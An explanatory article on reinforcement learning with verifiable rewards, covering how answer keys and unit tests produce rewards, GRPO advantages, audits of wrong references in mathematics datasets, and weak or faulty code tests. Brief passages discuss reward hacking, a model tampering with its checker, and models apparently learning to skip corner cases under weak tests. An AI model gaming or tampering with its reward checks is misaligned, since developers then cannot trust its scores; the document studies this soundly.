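# Wrong reference answers and spurious rewards in verifiable-reward training

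## How a reference answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a program that scores each response. The program compares mathematics responses with a stored answer key and runs code against stored tests. Developers use RLVR after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for the later phases of training. The better-known method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's preferences to score responses. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek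 had trained a strong reasoning model this way. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models.

Answer keys contain mistakes, and the programs that apply them also make errors. A 2025 result suggests that these errors do not always harm training in proportion to their number. Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's 2024 family of mathematics models, improved markedly on a standard test even when rewards were assigned at random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the finding and the dispute that followed. If random rewards can raise a score, a higher score after RLVR does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the checker. How much it learned from the checker depends on the steps between the stored answer and the change in the model.

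### One problem, eight responses

Suppose a training set contains this problem: "A bag contains 36 marbles, 12 of them red. Someone draws one at random. What is the probability that it is red?" The problem comes with a reference answer, here 1/3, which the checker will compare with a response.

Developers mostly collect references along with the problems. *Tulu 3* took about 15,000 problems with answers from two existing datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). *DeepSeek-R1* gathered 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and contests, leaving out proofs because they are hard to verify. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asks for a + b + c. Whole numbers are easy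 to compare, but the rewriting can introduce errors. In programming, the reference is a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* hid its tests from the model and used them to check speed as well as correctness.

The model then answers the problem several times. It picks each next token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, so the responses differ. Together they form the group. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question, while Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, sampled four. In the marble example, the model gives eight responses. Five end in 1/3. The other three compare the red marbles with the other 24 and end in 1/2.

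The checker turns each response into a number. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides this process into extracting part of the text, normalising it and comparing it with the reference. Extraction relies on convention. For example, DeepSeek required the final answer in a marked box, whereas *Tulu 3* took the last number in the response for GSM8K problems. Normalising removes mathematically meaningless differences in writing, such as extra spaces. The comparison can be a plain string match, a check that two numbers are close, or an attempt to show that two expressions are equal using algebra software. If the comparison succeeds, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. For code, the checker runs the program against the tests, and Cui and colleagues set the reward to the share of tests passed instead of all or nothing. The reasoning that led to the answer does not affect the reward.

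### From rewards to an update

The eight rewards are now 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and a training algorithm uses them to update the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less resource-intensive variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in *Tulu 3*. PPO trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO needs no such network because it compares each reward with the group's average. In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a learned reward model, but GRPO needs only one number per response, which a checker can also supply.

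Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the central formula with the stored answer in plain view:

$$A_i=\frac{R(y_i,a)-\operatorname{mean}_j R(y_j,a)}{\operatorname{std}_j R(y_j,a)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th response, $a$ is the reference, $R(y_i,a)$ is the checker's reward, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage. The mean and standard deviation are over all $G$ responses in the group. Every term on the right depends on $a$, so a mistake in the reference can affect the advantage of every response.

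In the marble example, the mean is 5/8 = 0.625. The standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484 if we divide by $G$, as Chen and colleagues do. Each right response then gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.775, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.291. The five upward pushes and three downward ones sum to zero. If the training set had stored 1/2 by mistake, the same arithmetic would have pushed the wrong responses up and the right ones down.

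The size of the push depends on how unusual a reward is within its group:

| Rewards of 1, out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with reward 1 | Advantage with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.775 | −1.291 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.646 | −0.378 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

When only one response in a group earns the reward, its advantage is more than three times that of a right response in the marble group. This helps when the response is a rare success on a hard problem, but does harm when the checker has rewarded it by accident. The scale of the reward does not matter. *DAPO* uses rewards of +1 and −1 where others use 1 and 0, and the advantages are the same.

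When all eight responses receive the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the version of the formula in Gupta and Joshi adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then all zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The model therefore learns only from problems where the checker marks some responses correct and others wrong. *DAPO* discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This was the last of several techniques added in training Qwen2.5-32B, another of Alibaba's 2024 models, and it raised the score on a competition test from 42% to 50%. A wrong reference that none of the eight responses matches also yields eight zeros, the same rewards as a problem that is too hard for the model.

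The advantages then enter the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{mean}_i\ \operatorname{mean}_t\ s_{i,t}\big]$$

$$s_{i,t}=\min\big(A_i\,w_{i,t},\ A_i\operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t})\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over problems $x$ and their groups. The score $s_{i,t}$ belongs to $y_{i,t}$, the $t$-th token of response $i$, and the two means average it over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model $\pi_\theta$ gives this token, after the problem and the tokens before it, divided by the probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$,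 the version that wrote the response. It starts at 1. Making the token more probable raises $J$ if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The last term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *DAPO* drops this term, and Cui and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero.

The clip term replaces any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$, and the minimum takes the smaller of the two products. Raising the probability of a token in a rewarded response therefore stops increasing the objective once that probability has grown by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08,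 which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chen and colleagues examine the argument that this difference favours text the model was already likely to produce. *DAPO* raised its upper $\varepsilon$ to 0.28, and Guo and colleagues used 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which almost removes the limit.

The advantage has no index $t$, so every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a digression. When a response reaches the right answer through a faulty step, training reinforces the faulty step too.

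### Where errors enter

A false positive is a wrong response that receives the reward, and a false negative is a correct response that does not. If one of the five right responses leaves its fraction as 12/36 and the checker only compares strings with 1/3, only four rewards remain, the mean falls to 0.5, and the 12/36 response gets an advantage of −1, the same as the three wrong responses. (Xin takes the 12/36 and 1/3 pair from the earlier literature on checker errors.) Training then makes its whole derivation less likely. Both definitions depend on what "correct" covers. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer with flawed steps counts as a false positive.

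The reference may be wrong, or it may record only one of several valid answers. Extraction may pick up the wrong text or none. The comparison may treat equal expressions as different or different ones as equal, and a test suite may be too lax or too strict. A model with access to the checker may also tamper with it. Zhu and Kang consider faulty comparisons mostly fixable engineering problems and wrong references the lasting bottleneck.

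Xin measured how common fixable checker errors still are by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and giving the rewrites to four widely used checkers. Any rejection was therefore a false negative. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were designed to handle. Difficult mathematics seldom caused the failures. For one popular library in its default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of them, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. One of the four checkers also produced false positives, because it accepts any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference. As a result, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

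These percentages are not error rates in training, because models add stray full stops less often than Xin's rewrites did. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on real responses to one set of competition problems. Checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

### The claim that the reward is exact

In February 2025 Cui and colleagues described exact match with the ground truth, a common name for the reference, as "unhackable rewards", and cited *Tulu 3* and *DeepSeek-R1* among the work that had adopted it. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task. Guo and colleagues had made a narrower case in January 2025. They chose rules for mathematics, code and logic because they had observed that neural reward models fall to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement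 learning, and retraining such models takes a lot of compute. They also said that the method requires a reliable verifier, and that a dependable reward is hard to build for writing. In March 2025 *DAPO* gave reward hacking as its reason for scoring final answers directly.

The comparison with reward models is fair on one point. A string match won't accept 1/2 for 1/3 however the response is worded, whereas a neural network that scores responses may well react to wording. But "unhackable" tends to blur the difference between a checker that wording can't influence and one that is always right. If 1/2 were stored as the answer to the marble problem, the checker would still be unaffected by wording, but it would reward the wrong answer every time. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that researchers often treat the checker's verdict as exact, and they cite the phrase from Cui and colleagues as their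 example.

### The tests that measure the gain

Researchers test models trained with RLVR on problems outside the training set. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of contests for school students. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest whose answers are all whole numbers. The year after the name is the edition used. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from a software project and runs the project's tests on the proposed fix.

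As Xin observes, the programs that compute rewards in training also score mathematics benchmarks. An error in the checker can therefore distort both the reward and the benchmark score used to measure what the reward achieved. A model's pretraining data may also contain test problems or their answers, which is called contamination. Zhu and Kang treat AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 as uncontaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because both appeared after the last update to the model's weights. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are older than the model.

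## Wrong and incomplete answer keys in mathematics datasets

Few of the people who wrote the answers in today's mathematics training sets expected programs to use them to grade models. GSM8K comes closest to being an exception. Freelancers on Upwork wrote its first word problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI then expanded the collection, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). GSM8K and MATH have only 7,473 and 12,000 training problems, respectively, so developers have turned to much larger compilations from the web.

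NuminaMath, with about 860,000 problems from nine sources, is one of the largest, and many later sets draw on it. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, filtered six of its sources together with MATH and two contest collections, and published the counts:

| Part of Big-Math | Origin of problems and answers | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-Math | Grade-school problems that a model wrote | 153,314 | 83,215 |
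| cn_k12 | Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 63,609 |
| olympiads | Web pages on international-level contests | 150,563 | 33,485 |
| MATH | High-school competitions | 12,000 | 9,257 |
| aops_forum | Posts on the Art of Problem Solving forum | 30,192 | 5,740 |
| GSM8K | Hired contractors | 7,473 | 3,254 |
| HARP | US national contests | 4,780 | 2,996 |
| Omni-MATH | 39 competition websites, with professional annotators | 4,428 | 2,478 |
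| amc_aime | Contest problems with solutions from the web | 4,070 | 78 |
| Reformulated | Multiple-choice problems from the rows above, rewritten by a model | – | 47,010 |

About a third of Big-Math's references are therefore answers to problems that a model made up.

NuminaMath has no separate answer field, so Albalak and colleagues searched each solution for the typesetting command that draws a box around a final result, and dropped solutions with no box or more than one. When the solution is a forum post, the reference answer is whatever the user put in the box. Much of NuminaMath also went through optical character recognition, which turns images of pages into text, and *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) attributes wrong questions and answers in the set to this step and to the parsing of web pages.

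Later datasets reuse problems from earlier ones, so an error in one source can carry over into the datasets built from it. *AceReason-Nemotron* combines NuminaMath with DeepScaleR, another compilation. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) uses about 30,000 problems drawn from NuminaMath, DeepScaleR, the *AceReason-Nemotron* data and Skywork-OR1.

*DAPO* rewrites the answers in its dataset, DAPO-Math-17k, as whole numbers, which can also make a clear answer ambiguous. For example, (1 + √2)/2 has the form (a + √b)/c with a + b + c = 5, but it also equals (2 + √8)/4, which gives a + b + c = 14. Unless the new problem asks for the simplest form, both totals are valid and the answer key contains only one of them.

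### Four faults that give the same wrong reward

The stored answer may be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of short word problems. Someone has 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The stored answer is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. The correct response, 14, therefore gets no reward (a false negative), and a response that needlessly divides 28 by 14 gets one (a false positive).

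In other cases the stored answer is valid but incomplete. Albalak and colleagues print a sample problem, without marking it as faulty, that asks for the angles at which the parabola y = x² − x meets the x-axis. The stored answer is 3π/4 and π/4, the directions of the curve measured from the positive axis. By the usual convention the angle between two lines is the smaller one, which is π/4 at both crossings, but a response that gives this answer does not match the key. Another of their samples asks for the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n+1)! and for its limit. The key contains only the limit, 1, although their filters were meant to remove questions with several parts. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro re-examine answers that a checker had marked wrong on DeepScaleR problems, and for 9.0% of them the key contained only some of the valid answers.

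An ill-posed problem has no single right answer to put in the key. Vendrow and colleagues quote a GSM8K problem in which ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and Mr. Sylas buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in 8 of the stalls. The answer is 192 with ten stalls and 176 with twenty. Whichever number the key contains, the reward depends on which stall count the response uses.

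Finally, the stored answer may be right but in a form that the checker can't match. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) reports this in multiple-choice problems from NuminaMath. Some questions ask for a letter while the stored answer is the text of the option, and others do the reverse, so a model that follows the instruction gets no reward. The paper also reports that Math-Verify, a widely used checking library, returns "false" when it fails internally on an equation it can't handle. These are faults of the checker, or of a mismatch between checker and key, but training uses only the reward and can't distinguish them from wrong answers.

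### How many items are faulty

Most of the careful error counts concern test problems. Vendrow and colleagues took random subsets of popular benchmarks, gave every question to several leading models of early 2025, and inspected by hand each question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. Of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected 1 answer, a total of 9%, although their introduction gives 5%. Of 300 SVAMP problems, they removed 27 and corrected 3, a total of 10%. They call their counts a lower bound, since the method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key.

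*KisMATH* (2025) reports a much lower figure for GSM8K. Its audit compared the answer keys of 1,000 test problems with the answers of one model, OpenAI's o3, and found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% in all. Using one model leaves fewer disagreements to inspect. The reviewers probably also judged questions by different standards, since the gap is almost entirely in the ambiguous questions. Wrong answers are around 1% or less in both audits. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. It used a statistical measure of how each question correlates with the others to select fifty suspect questions, which a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment then reviewed.

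GSM8K's training problems probably have similar faults, since the same project produced them, but these audits did not cover them. Scraped sets are likely to be worse. Several 2026 papers audited training data directly, and their numbers measure different things:

- In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol passed 2,242 of the 2,304 MATH problems at the hardest level. The other 62 (2.7%) failed a test that covered the wording of the problem and the worked solution as well as the answer, so the share of wrong answers is probably smaller.
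- In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a model removed 4,471 of 38,272 problems from a collection called OpenMath, or 11.7%. The instructions told it to look for missing figures, incomplete questions, requests for proofs and answers too long or vague to verify. A wrong answer was not among the grounds for removal, so a tidy but false number would have passed.
- *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) covers the part of NuminaMath that *Tulu 3* used, in which solutions contain runnable code. In a sample of 200, the stored answer agreed with the output of the solution's own code 93% of the time. With so small a sample, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, and some of it may come from code that prints the right answer differently. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because the same mistaken reasoning can produce both the code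 and the final answer.
- Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, inspected Open-RS, an open set of mathematics problems, by hand. They report "an error rate of 15" without a unit, presumably per cent. Nearly all the problems labelled "Hard" that looked easy and had no worked solution turned out to have wrong answers.

The Open-RS figure is the closest to an error rate for a named training set, but it is hard to use without knowing the unit or the sample size. As of late 2026, there seems to be no audit in which people solved a random sample of problems from NuminaMath, DeepScaleR or DAPO-Math-17k and reported how many stored answers were wrong.

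Outside mathematics, *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for multiple-choice science questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 independently reviewed 720 physics training items. Of these, 524 were left unchanged, 26 got a new answer letter, 64 needed the text of the labelled option rewritten, and 106 were removed because the two models did not reach the same judgment. More than a quarter of the items needed some intervention, but only 3.6% had a wrong letter that could be corrected. The removed items could be faulty or merely difficult.

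### Right answers that the checker refuses

Mismatched form may be the most common of the four faults, and *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it on the largest scale. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer each Big-Math problem four times. The rule-based checker released by Cui and colleagues rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged these responses, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of these confirmed all but one.

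In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report that rejected correct answers make up over 38% of the model's responses, but 38% is their share of the rejected responses only. The model wrote about a million responses, four for each of 251,122 problems, so the rejected correct answers are closer to 9% of the total. This fits better with Gupta and Joshi's finding across the literature that rule-based checkers recognise on average 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers. On general-science questions, the checkers recognise only 35% to 58%.

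Both models had accepted all 200 reviewed responses, so the review provides little evidence about correct answers that either model missed. The judging models also compared each response with the stored answer, and the procedure was not designed to find wrong references, though it happened to find three. The figure is therefore almost entirely an estimate of mismatched form.

Ordinary language caused most of the refusals, for example when the key or the response contained words as well as symbols. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by notation, such as when the key gives an interval and the response gives an inequality. The rate differed by source and was above 50% for the Chinese school exams, so the checker refused more correct answers than incorrect ones there.

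*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reports a similar result on a different dataset with a newer model family, Alibaba's Qwen3. It audits Qwen3 answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Excluding ambiguous cases, judges found that between 16.4% and 64.6% of these answers were correct, depending on model size.

Rejecting correct responses also reduces how much a model can learn from each batch. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult Big-Math problems, sampling eight responses per problem. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of problems, while the two judging models found none for 35%. In the 15% of problems that account for the difference, the model had produced at least one correct response, but the group contributed nothing to the update. By the end of training, the checker had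 rejected at least one correct response for about half the problems.

Their remedy is a small language model that rechecks every answer the rule-based checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. They also note that nobody has reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers. This matters because the recheck can change a reward from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so it cannot remove a reward that was given because the reference was wrong.

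### Keeping only the problems that a model can solve

Nobody can check several hundred thousand answers by hand, as Albalak and colleagues acknowledge, so developers mostly have a model solve each problem. They keep the problem if the model's answer matches the stored one.

*Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how PhysicsWallah, an Indian online-teaching company, filtered 1.78 million questions from its own question banks, where some answer keys were incorrect or inconsistent. Discarding questions with images, broken formulas or missing information left 1.36 million. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote one solution to each, and a smaller Qwen3 model checked whether its final answer matched the key. About 80% of the questions passed. The remaining questions got four new solutions each, and one match was enough to keep a question, which added another 8%.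 Sixteen more solutions to each question still unmatched added 4%.

The remaining 8% or so never matched and were removed, which reduced the total to 1.25 million and the mathematics part from 419,000 to 385,000. Rastogi and colleagues do not report how many of the 34,000 removed mathematics questions had wrong keys and how many were too hard for GPT-OSS-120B. They also do not describe a manual check of the questions that passed.

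Suppose that a single solution ends in the stored answer with probability $p$, and that the solutions are independent. A question gets up to 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 attempts, so it survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{21}$$

| Chance that one solution gives the stored answer | Accepted after 1 solution | Accepted after 5 | Accepted after 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
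| 5% | 5% | 23% | 66% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 19% |

The formula does not depend on whether the stored answer is right. If a hard question has a correct key and the model solves it in 1% of attempts, the filter deletes it 81% of the time, because none of the 21 attempts matches the key. If a question has a wrong key and 5% of solutions make the same mistake as whoever wrote it, the filter keeps the question 66% of the time. Making more attempts keeps more hard questions but also more mislabelled ones. Multiple-choice questions, which PhysicsWallah's banks include, are especially likely to be kept with a wrong key. A model picking at random among four options has a 99.8% chance of choosing the key's letter at least once in 21 attempts, even if that letter is wrong.

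Albalak and colleagues used an even more permissive rule. They generated 64 solutions per problem with Llama-3.1-8B and five to eight with the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, and kept the problem if any solution matched the stored answer. They admit that a stored answer may coincide with a common mistake and that their models probably can't solve the hardest problems. They did not apply the rule to MATH, GSM8K, HARP or Omni-MATH, which come with ready-made answers. When they later measured difficulty, Llama-3.1-8B solved almost none of the problems in HARP and Omni-MATH, so filtering with that model alone would have deleted most of both, including the one set with professional annotators.

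A stricter rule is to require that several solutions agree with each other. DeepMath-103K, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it, keeps problems for which a teacher model's solutions give consistent answers. This removes lucky matches, but at the price of more hard problems, on which solutions tend to vary. It also offers little protection against a mistake that the model makes every time. Garg and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and found that on difficult problems where none was correct, the model often repeated the same incorrect solution. (A problem with a wrong key would produce the same pattern, since a model that solved it correctly every time would appear to be repeating one error.)

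There is some evidence in favour of filtering. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, people who inspected the problems that DeepSeek-R1 consistently failed to solve often found them ambiguous or garbled, and the developers discarded the whole group. The paper gives no count, but the finding is plausible, because a stronger model fails fewer sound problems and so more of its failures will come from faulty ones. How many sound problems filtering removes depends on which model the developers are training. Rastogi and colleagues filtered with a 120-billion-parameter model and trained a 20-billion-parameter one, so they could still keep questions that the smaller model had failed four times out of four. A developer training its strongest model has no stronger one to filter with, and would lose many of the problems from which that model has most to learn.

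Other developers keep unsolved problems in the training set. *ReDiPPO* (2026), which trains on DAPO-Math-17k and part of DeepMath-103K, drops problems that the model solves in all eight attempts but keeps those it never solves, whatever the reason. If the reference answer to such a problem is wrong, the danger is that a single response matches it by accident and gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. That advantage is 2.646 after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Rastogi and colleagues only subtract the mean, which would make it 0.875.

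## Unit tests that reject correct programs or accept wrong ones

In programming tasks, the reference is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with a stored one. Unlike a mathematics answer key, which applies to the whole question even when it is wrong, a test suite covers only the inputs its writer chose. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and the tests use [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. An incorrect program that returns the last number in the list passes both tests.

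More tests make this kind of false positive less likely. If a bug affects a share $q$ of the possible inputs and the test writer picks $n$ inputs at random, all the tests miss the bug with probability $(1-q)^n$. A bug that affects 10% of inputs goes undetected 73% of the time with three tests and about three times in 100,000 with 100 tests. Real suites do worse because test writers do not pick inputs at random, and bugs tend to affect the unusual inputs that they forget to test.

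But any added test may be faulty, and most checkers reward only programs that pass every test, so one faulty test can cause every correct program to be rejected. If each test has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, a suite of three contains a faulty test 0.3% of the time, and a suite of 100 almost 10% of the time.

The simplest fault is a wrong expected result stored in the test. A test may also accept only one of several valid results, which is why *AceReason-Nemotron* excludes contest problems with more than one valid output from its code training. Or a test may check something the task description doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message. This happens often with tests from real software projects, because the person who wrote the test had usually already seen the fix. Each of these faults wrongly passes or fails the same program every time the model writes it, whereas much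 of the theory assumes random errors.

### Three tests against a hundred

Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP) is a collection of short programming exercises with about three tests each. A later project, EvalPlus, generated roughly a hundred extra tests per exercise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares the two suites in a controlled experiment. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small 2024 model from Alibaba, on 250 of the exercises for 400 steps, with eight programs per group. One arm used only the original tests to set the reward, and the other used only the extra tests. The arms were otherwise identical, and Zhang ran each five times with different random seeds. Zhang registered the analysis in advance, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 points on new exercises would count as harmless.

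The model earned 8.37 points more reward in training under the weaker original tests than under the stronger ones. Zhang scored both models with extra tests on 292 exercises outside the training set. The model trained on the stronger tests led by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74, so the difference in reward did not correspond to a measurable difference in skill.

That result looks less reassuring because both arms gained little. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, a second set of exercises. Zhang's upper bound on how much the weak tests lowered scores is 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the total gain.

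Zhang also tried to predict which exercises' original tests would accept wrong programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check marked 77 training exercises as leaky. On those exercises, 45.9% of the programs that later earned the reward failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others and about 15% overall.

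A program that fails the extra tests may still be correct. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that failed, using written rules and a human ruling on the disputed exercises, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the programs cluster in a limited number of exercises. The estimate fell from 69% in two steps as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests, so the true share could be even lower.

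Some of those faults are instructive:

- One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. EvalPlus took its stored results from a model solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests demand a wrong answer. For "Aaa" the stored result is 0, and the correct one is 1.
- Another asks the program to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. The model solution applies a further condition that the exercise never states, and programs that follow the exercise fail 38 of 111 tests.
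- A third asks whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one test uses an empty string. The exercise does not settle whether an empty expression is balanced. For 60 of the 81 audited programs, this was the only test they failed.

Zhang compared a test suite that accepts some wrong programs with one whose extra tests sometimes reject correct programs, and the held-out exercises were scored with the same kind of extra tests. Of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, about half were actually wrong. This may partly explain why the two arms ended so close together.

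The way GRPO assigns advantages may be another reason. Suppose a group contains three correct programs, two wrong ones that pass the weak tests, and three that fail. All five passing programs get the same advantage, +0.775, so training reinforces the correct and wrong ones equally. Training reinforces only wrong code when every rewarded program in the group is wrong, which happened for Qwen2.5-Coder in 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded program.

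Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to use the gaps in the tests. The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed flat throughout training. Before training, the model and two others already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the exercises where false positives persisted. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model was already making, though this part of the analysis was exploratory and not preregistered.

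Zhang repeated the whole experiment with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The share of truly wrong programs was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model, and the check before training again predicted where false positives would occur. The effect on skill was less consistent. On held-out exercises with leaky tests, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 1.60 points lower after training on the weak tests, but the DeepSeek model scored 1.39 points higher.

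### Larger models and harder problems

*AceReason-Nemotron* (May 2025) reports far worse effects. Nvidia trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, where a program must be both correct and fast. In two side experiments, the team deliberately added faulty problems to the training data.

In one experiment, developers added problems whose tests nobody could verify, or whose official solution failed its own tests. Accuracy on new problems levelled off early. They suspect that the model gave up correct algorithms because these earned no reward under the faulty tests, and then lacked them on other problems.

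The other experiment added problems with weak tests, some of them from the training data of DeepCoder, an earlier open model. Accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training. The suggested explanations, both guesses, are that the model learned to ignore corner cases or to write brute-force programs, which try every possibility and run too slowly on large inputs. The paper plots the results as curves but gives no scores in the text, and adding the problems changed the mix of problems as well as the quality of the tests. The experiments are good evidence that bad tests can do serious harm, but they don't reliably show how much.

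In a third experiment, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B (2025), on about 3,300 contest problems. They had a language model write nearly correct programs for each problem and then write tests to expose the mistakes. They kept about 40 varied tests per problem, the same number as in the older suite they compared against. With a reward of 1 or 0, the score on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems, was 65.41 with the older tests and 67.84 with the new ones.

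Invalid tests, such as ones whose input breaks the rules of the problem, also did harm. About 30% of the raw generated tests were invalid, and leaving out the filter that removes them lowered the score from 67.84 to 66.02, which erased most of the benefit. Even with the filter, a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were invalid.

To handle the remaining faulty tests, they give partial credit. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passes. This raised the score slightly further, to 68.39. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even these small partial rewards can produce large advantages. For example, a correct program that fails two faulty tests out of 40 can still get a large positive advantage if the others in its group pass only 20, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 would have given the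 whole group zeros. They report no spread across repeated runs, so the smallest differences in score may be noise.

Training length might explain why weak tests did almost no harm in the MBPP experiment and much more in these two. Zhang tested this by running the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps. The share of groups in which only wrong programs earned the reward did not grow for either model. The evidence against growth is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model, because the runs could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. It is weaker for Llama, where a rise of four points over the whole run would have gone unnoticed about 63% of the time.

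Even 800 steps is very little training, though. Zhang's counts imply only 16 programs per step, or 12,800 over the 800-step MBPP run. *AceReason-Nemotron* used 128 problems per step in its code training, with at least eight programs for each, so 13 of its steps involve more programs than that whole run. The continuation rules out rapid growth but has little bearing on training at the usual scale.

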